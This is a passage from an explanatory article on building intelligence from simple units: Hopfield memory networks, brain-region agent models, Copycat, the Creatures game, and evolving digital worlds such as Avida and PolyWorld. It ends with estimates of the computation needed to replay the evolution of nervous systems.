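A pair contributes +1 to the sum when its two states agree with the sign of its weight, and −1 when they do not.

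| Pair | Weight | Contribution with unit 2 flipped | Contribution after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | | 0 | 6 |
| Energy *E* | | 0 | −6 |

The energy falls from 0 to −6. It can never rise, provided that units update one at a time and each weight is the same in both directions, as it is under Hebb's rule. If unit *i* changes its state by *Δsᵢ* while the others stay as they are, only the pairs that include unit *i* are affected, and the energy changes by

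*ΔE = −Δsᵢ hᵢ*

A unit changes only when its state and input have opposite signs, and it then takes the sign of the input. *Δsᵢ* and *hᵢ* therefore have the same sign, so their product is positive and the energy falls. In the example, *Δs₂* is −2 and *h₂* is −3, so *ΔE* is −6. Four units have only 16 joint states, so the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network must stop in a state that no single unit's update would change.

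### Why timing matters

The proof fails if units update at the same time. For example, two units joined by a weight of +1, which favours equal states, might start at (+1, −1). Each unit's input is the other's state, so if both update at once, they become (−1, +1). The next update switches them back, and they alternate for ever while the energy stays at +1.

If the units take turns and unit 1 goes first, it becomes −1. Unit 2 then has an input of −1 and is already −1, so the network settles at (−1, −1) with an energy of −1. If unit 2 goes first, the network settles at (+1, +1). Either change alone would lower the energy, but making both at once leaves it unchanged.

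Hopfield also had a biological reason for avoiding simultaneous updates. He saw no evidence that neurons across the brain follow a common clock, and he thought signal delays between them would make such a clock useless. In his model, each neuron updates at random times, at some average rate.

### Choosing between memories

A network can store several patterns if the designer adds their weights together. If the four-unit network also stores (+1, +1, −1, −1), most of the weights cancel, leaving −2 between units 1 and 4, −2 between units 2 and 3, and zero everywhere else. When the network starts at (+1, +1, +1, −1), which is one flip away from each memory, units 2 and 3 both have an input of −2. Whichever of the two updates first flips to −1, and the network recovers one complete memory instead of a blend of both. It recovers the first pattern if unit 2 updates first and the second if unit 3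 does.

Hopfield considered this an important advantage over earlier memory networks, whose output was proportional to their input. Those networks responded to a mixture of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another with a mixture of the two responses, which was generally meaningless. His network would very probably produce only the first response. He attributed his results to the on-off switch and to connections that run in both directions, so that each unit's output eventually affects its own input.

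Cancelled weights are also why such a memory fills up. Hopfield found that a network of *N* units can hold about 0.15*N* random patterns before errors become severe. With 100 units, recall was almost always perfect for 5 patterns, but when 15 were stored, about half came back with fewer than five wrong units and the rest turned into something quite different. Adding patterns beyond the limit eventually makes all of them irretrievable. One remedy is to keep every weight within a small range, such as −3 to +3, so that the network gradually forgets old patterns and keeps recent ones.

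The network can also settle into a state that nobody stored. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, which has every unit reversed and is always equally stable. About 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the other 5% ended very near a stored pattern. When the network started instead from a damaged memory, with no more than five of the 30 units wrong, it reached the nearest memory over 90% of the time.

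The retrieval is a clear example of emergence, because no unit's rule refers to a pattern or to recalling one. The content, however, comes from whoever chose the patterns. Hopfield also said that something else should already have coded the input suitably. For vision, an earlier stage should have extracted the features of the image, so most of the work of recognizing a friend in a photograph would happen before the memory received anything.

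### Brain regions as units

Joyce, Laurienti and Hayasaka (2012), in *Complexity in a brain-inspired agent-based model*, used 90 much larger units, each representing a region of the human brain. They derived the links between units from functional magnetic resonance imaging scans, which use changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity. Two regions have a positive link if they tended to become active together while the person rested, and a negative link if one tended to become active as the other became quiet. The links record correlations, not nerve fibres, so two regions may be linked only because a third influences both.

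Their patent application, *Agent-Based Brain Model and Related Methods* (2014), explains how the model runs. Each region is on or off. Its next state depends on three bits, each of which is 1 or 0:

- the positive bit, which is 1 if the weighted share of its positively linked neighbours that are on exceeds a threshold
- the self bit, which is 1 if the region itself is on
- the negative bit, which is 1 if the weighted share of its negatively linked neighbours that are on exceeds a second threshold

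Three bits have eight possible combinations, and a rule table gives the next state for each. The researchers' example is Rule 110, which they borrowed from the study of cellular automata:

| Positive bit | Self bit | Negative bit | Region's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | off (0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | on (1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | on (1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | off (0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | on (1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | on (1) |
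| 0 | 0 | 1 | on (1) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off (0) |

The last column, read downwards, gives the rule's number in binary: 01101110, which is 110 in decimal. Suppose both thresholds are 60%, and a region has two positive neighbours, both on, and two negative neighbours, one of them on. The positive bit is then 1 and the negative bit is 0. If the region is on, its combination is 110 and it stays on. If it is off, its combination is 100 and it stays off.

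There are 2⁸, or 256, possible tables. All 90 regions use the same table and update at the same time, so the model is not guaranteed to settle quickly as a Hopfield network does. Under Rule 27 it soon reaches a short cycle. Under Rule 41 one cycle lasted more than 680,000 steps, and the researchers concluded that behaviour under such rules is very difficult to predict.

### Finding a rule by selection

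Joyce and colleagues tested the model on two standard problems. In density classification, all the regions must end up on if more than half started on, and off otherwise. In synchronization, all the regions must switch on and off together in alternate steps. Both would be trivial for a central controller that could count the active regions, but they are harder here because each region receives signals only from its neighbours. In the version with only strong links, each region has an average of 21.8 neighbours, or about 24% of the network.

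The researchers found the rules with a genetic algorithm, a selection procedure like the one that produced Adrian Thompson's circuit. Each candidate was a string of 22 bits, with 7 for each of the two thresholds and 8 for the rule table, which allows about 4.2 million candidates. The researchers report that testing one candidate for a similar problem took about 20 seconds. At that speed, testing them all would take more than two and a half years. A companion paper, *A genetic algorithm for controlling an agent-based model* (2012), calls the number of possibilities unreasonably large for a brute-force search.

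The search began with 100 random candidates. The computer ran each one from 100 starting states, ranging from all regions off to all regions on, and scored it by the share that it got right. It kept the best 20 and, for variety, 10 of the others chosen at random. It then made 70 new candidates by combining parts of these and flipping three random bits in each. If the candidates became too similar while their scores were still low, it flipped more bits. The search ran for 100 generations. (Neural cellular automata, a later design, use a small trained neural network in place of a rule table.)

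Synchronization was easy for the search, which solved it within a few generations on every network, including random ones. A table only has to turn "all on" into "all off" and the reverse. Its first and last entries do this, and the other six can bring the network to either state.

The networks performed differently on density classification. When every region had a link to every other, the search found a perfect rule after four generations, but each region then had information about the whole brain. With only the strong links, the best score was about 80%. It rose to about 87% when the researchers gave all the remaining links equal strength, perhaps because the weaker ones had carried too little signal between clusters of regions. Most mistakes occurred when close to half the regions were on at the start. When the researchers shuffled the links at random, the search failed, and its best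 rules always turned every region on or always turned every region off.

Joyce and colleagues concluded that the brain's architecture is suited to computation, far more so than a random network. Their results support a difference between the brain network and the shuffled ones, but the shuffling didn't preserve how many positive and negative links each region had, so the pattern of connections may not be the only cause. The researchers also ran the density task on a plain row of 149 cells, each responding to itself and three neighbours on either side, and the best rules scored 95%. Those rules had 128 table entries, compared with 8 for the brain network, so the comparison is uneven, but the result shows that a network doesn't need the layout of a brain to do the task.

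Rule 248, the winning rule for the equal-strength network, is close to a majority vote. A region comes on if about half or more of its positive neighbours are on, and a region that is already on also stays on if about half or more of its negative neighbours are on. According to *A Solution to the Challenge of Optimization on "Golf-Course"-Like Fitness Landscapes*, Moreira and colleagues showed that a majority rule can solve density classification when communication is noisy, there are enough agents, and the network combines tight local clusters with short routes between them.

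Joyce, Hayasaka and Laurienti (2013) followed up with five volunteers' brain networks in *The Human Functional Brain Network Demonstrates Structural and Dynamical Resilience*. They removed nine of the 90 regions and ran the rule again without a new search. Accuracy remained high, even when the missing regions were the best connected, and did not differ significantly from that of the intact network. They suggested that tight local clusters make the task possible, because random networks lack them and simple rows of cells have them. This explanation fits the evidence better than one that depends on something special to brains.

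The same paper contrasts the model with artificial neural networks, whose connections change during training. The brain model's connections stay fixed, so the researchers say it can take on a new task without retraining. Each new task still requires a new search for the rule. The researchers' patent application goes much further, claiming the use of the model for emergent cognition, thought and consciousness. The network detects majorities and makes mistakes when the count is close, which is no evidence for those claims.

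Region-sized units are more convincing as a way to study brains. In one demonstration, Joyce and colleagues switched on only the eight regions of the default mode network, which is active when a person is at rest, and the activity spread to many other regions. When they cut every link to two of the eight, the activity spread far less. Parente and Colosimo (2018), in *Anticorrelations between Active Brain Regions*, adapted the model to study negative correlations. They used a different rule, in which a region becomes excitable, then active, then temporarily unresponsive.

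In *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation*, Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2024) modelled each region as two interacting populations of cells, one that excites and one that inhibits. They built stable states into the network, much as Hopfield had, and trained it to classify small images, including handwritten digits.

### Small processes that solve an analogy

In Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s, the units are small pieces of code called codelets. They work together on puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* change to?"

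Many people answer *iijjll*. They see *iijjkk* as three pairs, match the last pair with the *c*, and move it forward one letter. But *iijjkl* is also defensible, because it changes only the last letter. So is *iijjkd*, if the rule is "replace the last letter with *d*". The difficulty is deciding which features of the strings matter, and Copycat has no central procedure for deciding this.

The program picks codelets at random from a pool, favouring those with higher urgency. One codelet might detect that *b* follows *a* in the alphabet. Another might detect that two neighbouring letters are both *i*, and a third might propose grouping them. Others test proposals and build the ones that pass, sometimes breaking up a rival structure. The program runs one codelet at a time, but each does so little that many lines of investigation advance side by side. It spends more time on the promising ones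 and gradually drops the rest.

Codelets also affect a network of concepts, which includes "successor", "same", "letter", "group" and "rightmost". When a codelet groups the two *i*s, the concepts "same" and "group" become more active. This adds more codelets to the pool to look for other groups, so the program soon tends to find *jj* and *kk*. Another codelet may then match the *c* in *abc* with the group *kk*, since both are rightmost. The match requires "letter" in the first string to correspond to "group" in the second, which Hofstadter and Mitchell called a slippage. The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" then becomes "replace the rightmost group with its successor", and the answer is *iijjll*.

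A number called the temperature controls how random the choices are. It is high at first, when the program has found little structure, so codelets try many things. It falls as the structures fit together better, and the program tends to stick with them. Unlike the energy of a Hopfield network, the temperature can rise again if a structure breaks. Because of the randomness, different runs can produce different answers, and a run that never groups the *k*s may end with *iijjkl*.

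Copycat can therefore arrive at an interpretation that no codelet contains. But Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied the alphabet, the concepts and the types of codelet, and the program does not learn new ones or improve from one puzzle to the next. It is a hybrid of handwritten symbols and a bottom-up process for deciding how to apply them.

### Choosing the size of the unit

The most obvious advantage of larger units is that they require less computation. The scans that Joyce and colleagues used in 2013 divided the grey matter into 15,996 small volumes, but to limit computation in the agent-based model, they averaged these into 90 regions, which reduced the number of possible pairs from about 128 million to 4,005. Models with larger units can also handle more interesting tasks sooner. Copycat solves analogies that would be a distant goal for someone wiring up integrate-and-fire neurons, and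 a person can read its groups and matches directly.

The disadvantage is that the model leaves out whatever happens inside a unit. The two patterns in the four-unit Hopfield network both have two units on and two off, so a larger model that treated the network as one region and recorded only how active it was would represent both memories identically. Timing can also be lost. A unit that responds to average firing rates can't distinguish two inputs that arrive together from two that arrive 10 milliseconds apart, a difference that determined whether the neuron fired in the integrate-and-fire example.

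A larger unit also contains more of what the designer already knows. An integrate-and-fire neuron contains a voltage and a threshold, while a codelet may contain the idea of alphabetical order. In *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a system with much larger units, modules that correspond to areas of the cortex. An image-recognition network serves as the primary visual cortex, and a language model serves as an area at the front of the brain that handles complex thought. They chose this scale because they considered it impossible to model the neural circuits directly. If such a system solved a hard problem, its success might be mostly due to the language model. An experimenter would have to give the same problem to the language model alone to find out whether the brain-like arrangement had contributed anything.

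However, a model can omit some details without losing anything. Hopfield compared his approach to the physics of sound. Sound waves need molecules to collide, but almost any reasonable force between the molecules will produce suitable collisions. Similarly, he tested his model with every weight reduced to its sign, +1 or −1. The simplified network made about as many errors with 9 patterns as the original did with 12, so the exact weights improved the memory but were not essential to it.

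A modeller can use the same test to choose a unit, by simplifying it until the behaviour of interest breaks down. This was straightforward for Hopfield's memory because he could count the wrong units after each recall. Nobody can run the test for general intelligence until a simulation shows enough of it for a loss to be measurable.

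## What have simulated creatures and evolving digital worlds achieved?

Some researchers have simulated whole animals, with a brain, a body and a world to live in. Others have let part of the design evolve, using digital organisms that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. The simulated animals learn simple habits and the evolving populations have produced features that nobody designed, but none of these systems has come close to general intelligence.

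### How a creature in *Creatures* works

Steve Grand's game *Creatures* is the best-documented attempt to build an animal from simulated parts. The player raises small, furry, two-legged animals called norns. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra described the design in a technical report, *Creatures* (1996), shortly before the game went on sale, and published a version as a conference paper the next year.

A norn starts as a genome, a string of bytes divided into about 320 genes. Each gene specifies a structure, such as a group of neurons or a chemical reaction. Traits such as bravery and resistance to disease depend on how these structures interact, because no gene codes for them directly. The designers produced puberty and death from old age with genes that switch on later in life.

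The genes build a brain of about 1,000 neurons in nine groups, called lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections. Each neuron has a state that its inputs push up or down and that drifts back towards a resting level, like the voltage in the integrate-and-fire model. The neuron outputs its state if the state is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. The genes also supply the formula that combines the inputs. One formula adds them all to the previous state, while another leaves out the previous state and gives zero unless every input is active.

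The brain first selects something to attend to. Each class of object has its own neuron, like the "food" neuron that responds to a carrot, and these neurons compete. The norn looks at an object of the winning class and directs its next action at it. This saves a lot of computation because the brain handles one object at a time, but it limits the norn to thoughts of the form "push it" or "eat it".

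Information about the object and the norn's own condition then reaches a perception lobe with about 128 inputs. From there it goes to the largest lobe, Concept Space, whose 640 neurons each respond to a combination of one to four inputs. A norn might have one neuron for "food" and another for "food, and I am hungry". The 640 neurons can cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 11 million possible combinations, so they start with random connections, settle on combinations that occur, and drop those that never prove useful. Grand and colleagues acknowledged several problems with this method but said that "on the whole it works".

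The last stage is a decision lobe of 16 neurons, one for each possible action, such as "activate it" or "walk west". Each neuron adds up the signals for its action from the Concept Space neurons and subtracts the signals against it. The norn performs the action whose neuron is most active.

### How a norn learns

A simulated chemistry provides the feedback for learning. Hunger, pain, tiredness and other drives are chemicals, and a higher concentration means a more urgent drive. Events in the world release further chemicals that raise or lower the drives, through two kinds of reaction:

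*drive raiser → drive + punishment*

*drive reducer + drive → reward*

Because the second reaction uses up the drive, a norn is rewarded only for reducing a drive it has. Suppose a food releases 40 units of a hunger reducer and 10 units of a chemical that raises sleepiness, and one unit of each reacts with one unit of drive. A norn with 100 units of hunger receives 40 units of reward and 10 of punishment. One with only 5 units of hunger receives 5 of reward and 10 of punishment. The same food therefore teaches a hungry norn to eat and a full one not to, without needing a rule about fullness.

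The reward may arrive some time after the action, so the brain needs a way to credit the right connections. A connection becomes sensitive to reward and punishment when it carries a signal to the currently active decision neuron, and this sensitivity then fades. If a norn looks at a shower, activates it and feels warmer a moment later, the connection from "shower" to "activate it" is still sensitive and grows stronger. A connection last used a minute earlier hardly changes.

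Each connection also has two weights. The short-term weight changes sharply after a single event and then drifts back towards the long-term weight, which moves more slowly towards the short-term one. A norn that hurts itself on a machine will avoid it at once, but the fear mostly fades if nothing bad happens on later visits, because the long-term weight is in effect an average over many experiences.

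The combinations in Concept Space let a norn apply what it has learned to new objects. A norn that has had bad experiences with big things and things with staring eyes will be wary of the first big, staring thing it meets, because both memories become active. If it turns out to be friendly, the norn can learn the exception, because the neuron for the whole combination also learns from the encounter.

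Norns can also learn simple verb-object phrases from the player, from a teaching machine in the game or from each other. The player can stroke a norn to reward it or slap it to punish it.

### What the norns could not learn

A norn cannot learn a new kind of action, because its decision lobe has a fixed set of 16. It also cannot plan. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described norns as habit machines. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, rats often act on more than habit. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make it ill after it eats that food. When the rat returns to the lever, it often presses less, even before it gets any more of the food. It apparently knows what the lever produces and no longer wants it. A norn's connection from "lever" to "push it" records only that pushing was good in the past, so the norn would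 keep pushing until it was punished.

Grand and colleagues called the brain model unambitious and said it severely limited the range of mental functions that could arise. They had also tried letting neurons compete to represent a pattern, but this caused problems and they left the mechanism disconnected.

It is hard to say how intelligent norns are, because the report contains no experiments. "Sales figures will be our results," its authors wrote. They said that the creatures appeared to learn, and that norns had seemed to cooperate in playing with a ball or to chase one another out of unrequited love. But they could not tell how much of this was real and how much the observer was reading into it. A fairly simple test would have been to raise one group of norns normally and another with reinforcement switched off, then compare how long they survived.

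The game succeeded commercially, with Times Higher Education reporting sales of 600,000 copies. It also reported that Dave Cliff, an artificial life researcher whom Grand had asked to evaluate the game, found it to be one of the most complex artificial life environments ever created. Cliff then joined the project as a consultant and became an author of the report, so he did not remain an independent evaluator.

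Norns also breed. A child's genome combines stretches of both parents' genomes, cut at the boundaries between genes, with occasional duplications, omissions and mutations. Grand and colleagues made sure that mutations could not crash the program, and they hoped that millions of norns on players' computers would evolve along different paths and develop local dialects. Players found mutants, including norns that could not see and some that never died because their digestion was too efficient. These mutations changed individual parts of the norns, but they do not show that the norns' brains became more capable over the generations. The players who chose which norns to breed were not usually selecting for intelligence.

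### Phantasia

Grand's current project, Phantasia, aims at an ability that norns lacked, imagining the future. On its home page, *Φαντασία*, he writes that he wants to know how neurons and chemicals can gain this ability. He had worked on the project for more than a decade, at first with Kickstarter crowdfunding, and said that it still had "a very long way to go".

Its creatures, loosely based on alpacas, live near an imaginary English village. Their bodies obey simulated physics, so they have to contract muscles and push against the ground to walk. Phantasia points out that a conventional game character, which plays a recorded animation, would move exactly the same way without a floor.

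In Phantasia's *Welcome back part 2* (2024), Grand reported that the creatures could walk, trot and gallop "after a fashion". He had completed the brain's structure, although hundreds of parameters still needed adjusting. The creatures could infer another creature's feelings from its expression and behaviour, and learn by watching. If one discovered that a button lit a fire, another that had seen this might press the button the next time it was cold. Grand admitted that he had to "cheat" somewhat to make this work on a personal computer, because a real animal has to translate what it sees another do into its own movements. He had also removed the creatures' ability to learn human words, which he thought looked fake.

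The same post describes a failure that nobody would have programmed on purpose. A creature would glimpse something behind it, decide that the best view was back between its legs, and walk around for an hour with its head dragging along the ground. This is a good example of the side effects Grand hopes for, although it made the creature less competent.

Grand later released a version numbered 0.1.0, and Phantasia offers paying members a download for Windows and Linux. He wrote the latest news post, Phantasia's undated *Er, unexpected snag!*, from hospital while awaiting open-heart surgery. He still had no new build but intended to finish what he called his life's work. All the claims about what the creatures can do are his own, and nobody appears to have tested them independently. Even if they are accurate, the post does not describe a creature that imagines several futures and chooses between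 them.

### A simulated mind with designed parts

Researchers at the Vienna University of Technology wanted to build a single model of the whole human mind. Their project was called ARS, short for Artificial Recognition System (Lotfi, 2014, *Implementation of psychoanalytic defense mechanisms*, a thesis from the project). Samer Schaat, Alexander Wendt and colleagues presented it in 2014 in *ARS: An AGI Agent Architecture*. The group, which included a psychoanalyst, took the model's outline from Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis because they thought it offered an unusually complete account of how the mind's functions fit together.

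In ARS, a simulated body produces needs, such as for food, and the model turns these into drives. The model groups sensory signals into "neuro-symbols", which stand for things such as a shape or an object. It links each drive to memories of what has satisfied it before. A drive's demand may conflict with internalized social rules, Freud's superego. Defence mechanisms then weaken the demand, redirect it or keep it out of the part of the model that corresponds to conscious thought. That part compares the remaining options, makes a plan and acts.

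Zeilinger (2012) evaluated agents of this kind in predefined scenarios in Bubble World, a two-dimensional artificial-life simulator. In a typical scenario, a hungry agent sees food while another agent is nearby, and can eat the food, share it or fight over it. Experimenters can change the strength of a drive or social rule and see whether the agent's choice changes as the theory predicts. In a later paper on SiMA, the successor to ARS, Schaat, Wendt and colleagues argued that such simple scenarios are useful for developing and testing a model's basic functions and for checking whether assumptions from different disciplines are consistent.

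The scenarios show that the parts can work together, which is not trivial when the original theory is written in prose. However, they are weak evidence about intelligence, because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted in each scenario and could adjust the model until it appeared. ARS is also only partly bottom-up. Its simulated world contains interacting agents, but each agent is built from functions such as "defence" and "planning", which people designed by hand. If an agent shares its food because a social rule outweighs its hunger, the programmers supplied both the rule and the means of weighing it against hunger.

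### Evolving a complex function in Avida

Evolution can produce structures that no designer has thought of. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, using software called Avida. Its organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The organisms live on a grid that holds 3,600, and each newborn replaces an existing one.

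The experiment concerned a logical function called EQU, for "equals". To compute it, an organism has to read two strings of ones and zeros and output a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, the right answer is 1001. The only logical operation in the organisms' programming language was NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

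Every population began with an organism of 50 instructions that could copy itself but perform no logical functions. With 26 possible instructions in each position, there are more than 10⁷⁰ programs of that length, far too many to search blindly.

In one set of 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions with extra computing time, which lets an organism copy itself faster. The reward was 2ⁿ, where *n* is the minimum number of NAND operations that the function needs. NOT, which turns each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, needs one and earned 2, while EQU needs five and earned 32. In the other 50 populations, they rewarded only EQU.

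| | Reward for all nine functions | Reward for EQU only |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 50 | 50 |
| Populations that evolved EQU | 23 | 0 |

The populations in the second set produced more different programs on average, because their organisms tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. But they did not evolve EQU, because selection did not favor the simpler functions from which it could be built.

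No particular simpler function was essential, and different populations reached EQU by different routes. The first organisms to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. In the population that the researchers traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and the function disappeared when the researchers reversed the earlier, harmful mutation.

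This is strong evidence that mutation and selection can build something complicated that no one designed. Lenski and colleagues knew that NOT and AND are useful steps towards EQU, and they could check each function automatically. Doing the same for general intelligence would be hard, because nobody has a comparable list of steps towards it. A designer could reward skills such as remembering a location or using a tool, but might choose skills that don't lead to intelligence. In nature, each step had to be useful for survival in its own right, which is the reason for trying to evolve brains in a world where survival is the only reward.

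### Does selection make brains more complex in PolyWorld?

Larry Yaeger built such a world, PolyWorld, in the 1990s. Its creatures search a flat landscape for food, and can eat, mate, fight, move and turn. The computer draws each creature's view as a strip of coloured pixels, so, unlike a norn, the creature has to learn to recognize food. Genes determine the number of neurons and how densely groups of them are connected, and a form of Hebb's rule changes the connections during life. Creatures have offspring if they find enough energy and a mate, not because a formula scores them highly.

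Yaeger and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns found in 2006 that the creatures' neural complexity tended to rise over the generations. Their measure of complexity, taken from neuroscience, is low when neurons act independently or all do the same thing, and highest when neurons do different things but still influence one another.

Such a rise does not prove that selection favours complexity. If the first creatures have nearly the simplest brains their genes allow, random changes can hardly make them simpler, so average complexity will drift upwards even if selection does not favour it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall and ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other direction.

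Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008) separated the two explanations in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*. They ran ten simulations with natural selection and paired each with a second run without it. In the second run, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the computer picked at random which agents died and which became parents. Mutation continued as usual, so any difference in complexity between the paired runs had to come from selection.

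At first, complexity rose significantly faster in the runs with selection than in the random runs. It then levelled off, while complexity in the random runs kept rising and eventually became higher. The researchers concluded that selection had increased complexity while bigger or better-connected brains helped the creatures survive, and had then held it steady once they had a good enough way of living in that world.

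The result counts against the idea that evolution in a computer will keep producing better brains if it runs for long enough. It also shows that the complexity measure can't be used to measure intelligence, because the random runs ended with the more complex brains even though those brains hadn't been selected for finding food or doing anything else.

### Why evolving worlds run out of novelty

PolyWorld's plateau is typical. Thomas Ray's Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs, began in 1990 with an organism of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other organisms exploited the parasites. Later changes were smaller and less interesting, and much of the evolution consisted of programs getting shorter.

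Researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. They do not agree on why simulations lack it. In Avida's nine-function experiment, an organism that performs all nine functions can gain only by becoming more efficient. In PolyWorld, food never gets better at avoiding being eaten, so a creature that can find it gains little from a better brain. A world's rules may also be too limited to produce anything more interesting, however long evolution continues. And a computer holds a few thousand organisms where nature has trillions, so rare, useful mutations have far fewer chances to appear.

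Tierra's parasites suggest a partial remedy, making the organisms part of each other's environment so that every improvement in one creates a new problem for others. But an arms race can repeat itself, with old defences returning as old attacks do, or end when one side can't improve any further.

Measuring novelty is difficult too, because random mutation produces endless new genomes that make no difference. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) give every component of a system, such as a gene or a type of organism, a counter that goes up for as long as the component exists. A useful component should persist and build up a high count. To see how high a count can get by luck, they run a "shadow" copy of the world in which selection is random, much as Yaeger and colleagues did later. They treat a component as a real innovation once its count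 exceeds what the shadow run produces.

Evolution counts as unbounded under this test if such innovations keep arriving and their variety or total activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues applied the test to the fossil record and two artificial worlds, and found unbounded growth only in the fossil record.

Alastair Channon's world Geb passed a version of the test in 2001. Its creatures evolve neural networks and can succeed only by competing with one another. But Geb did not produce anything that people would recognize as advanced intelligence, so a steady supply of useful innovations may be necessary but not enough. In 2019, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues published the MODES toolbox, which splits the idea into separate measures of change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity, and counts only lineages that survive for some time.

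Another approach is to evolve the challenges too. In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced POET, a program that creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moves a walker from one course to another. Some walkers learned courses on which training from scratch failed, because they had first learned useful skills on other courses. The following year, the group counted how many new courses the program had invented and solved. The count levelled off for the original version but continued to rise for an improved one that could generate more varied terrain. The program could vary the terrain but not the kind of task, so the walkers still learned only to walk.

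In late 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues built a program that searches for rules that make simple artificial worlds keep producing novel images. It measures novelty by how much the images' representations change in a neural network trained on images and text. People used to judge this novelty by eye, but a world can keep looking different without its inhabitants learning anything.

### Two blueprints for evolving general intelligence

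Two research groups have published proposals for how evolution in a simulation might lead to AGI, but they had little or no evidence at the time that the method would work.

Pontes-Filho and Nichele (2019), in *A Conceptual Bio-Inspired Framework for the Evolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed to evolve creatures whose brains are networks of spiking neurons. The wiring, types of neuron and types of learning would evolve, but a newborn would not inherit the strengths of its parents' connections. It would have to learn these during its life, without a teacher, from the effects of its actions. The environment would also change, so a creature that had only inherited the right responses to the old environment would fail, and selection should favour the ability to learn. Pontes-Filho and Nichele hoped to produce the simplest form of general intelligence, far below the human level.

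In 2022, the two researchers and several colleagues tested a version of this proposal on three tasks in *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence*. In one, an agent had to tell food from poison, even though the two could swap appearance during the agent's life. The others were to reproduce the behaviour of simple logic gates and to balance a pole on a moving cart. Evolution found fairly small networks that solved each task, which supports the idea that selection in a changing world can produce learning. However, the tasks are very easy by AI standards. The researchers also ran evolution separately for each one, so the experiment doesn't show that a single network could acquire many different skills.

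Karol Gregor and Frederic Besse of DeepMind went further in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021). They proposed a world that starts with only small elements and no creatures. Each element contains a small neural network, exchanges information with other elements, and obeys rules resembling physics. Elements can join together, move, and use energy to change other elements. Groups that happen to maintain and copy themselves would spread, and as they competed they might evolve bodies and eventually brains. The programmer would not have to decide where one organism ends and another begins.

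The proposal is attractive because its design sets no upper limit on what the organisms could become. But reproduction, bodies and nervous systems all have to evolve before intelligence can begin to improve. Gregor and Besse built a simplified version and discussed what scaling it up would require. Nobody seems to have published a large-scale test of the full proposal.

In the 2024 paper *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a simulated "soup" with short random programs, then repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result, and separated them again. While joined, the programs could overwrite each other. Nothing in the setup rewarded copying, yet in many runs programs that copied themselves appeared and took over. Self-copying, the first step toward evolving intelligence, can therefore arise from random material within a practical amount of computing,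 at least in a programming language that makes it easy. The step from copying to thinking is much longer, and this experiment can't be used to estimate its length.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

If these worlds are limited only by their size, a large enough computer would solve the problem. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated how large it would need to be in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She based the estimate on how much computation all the nervous systems in our ancestry had performed since the first neurons appeared. She measured this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetical operation on a computer.

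Most animals in that history were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as typical and assumed that imitating its nervous system would take about 10⁴ FLOP per second. She assumed about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over a billion years, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds:

*10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP*

Her rounded figure was 10⁴¹. Nick Bostrom's estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014) shows how uncertain such numbers are. He calculated that simulating a billion years of neural evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending mainly on how much detail each neuron needs. That is about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year.

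For comparison, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's language model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is among the largest published estimates for a training run. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger.

Current AI chips perform about 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, more than 100 million years of the world's present energy consumption.

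Cotra's estimate could be much too high. Evolution selected mostly for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease. A programmer can select for intelligence directly, skip the long periods when little happened, and start with a neuron that already works. But the estimate covers only nervous systems. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, and the history of PolyWorld suggests that an environment that takes little computation may not be enough. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a 10% weight in her forecast, and her other estimates, which were based on how much a single brain computes or learns, were far lower.

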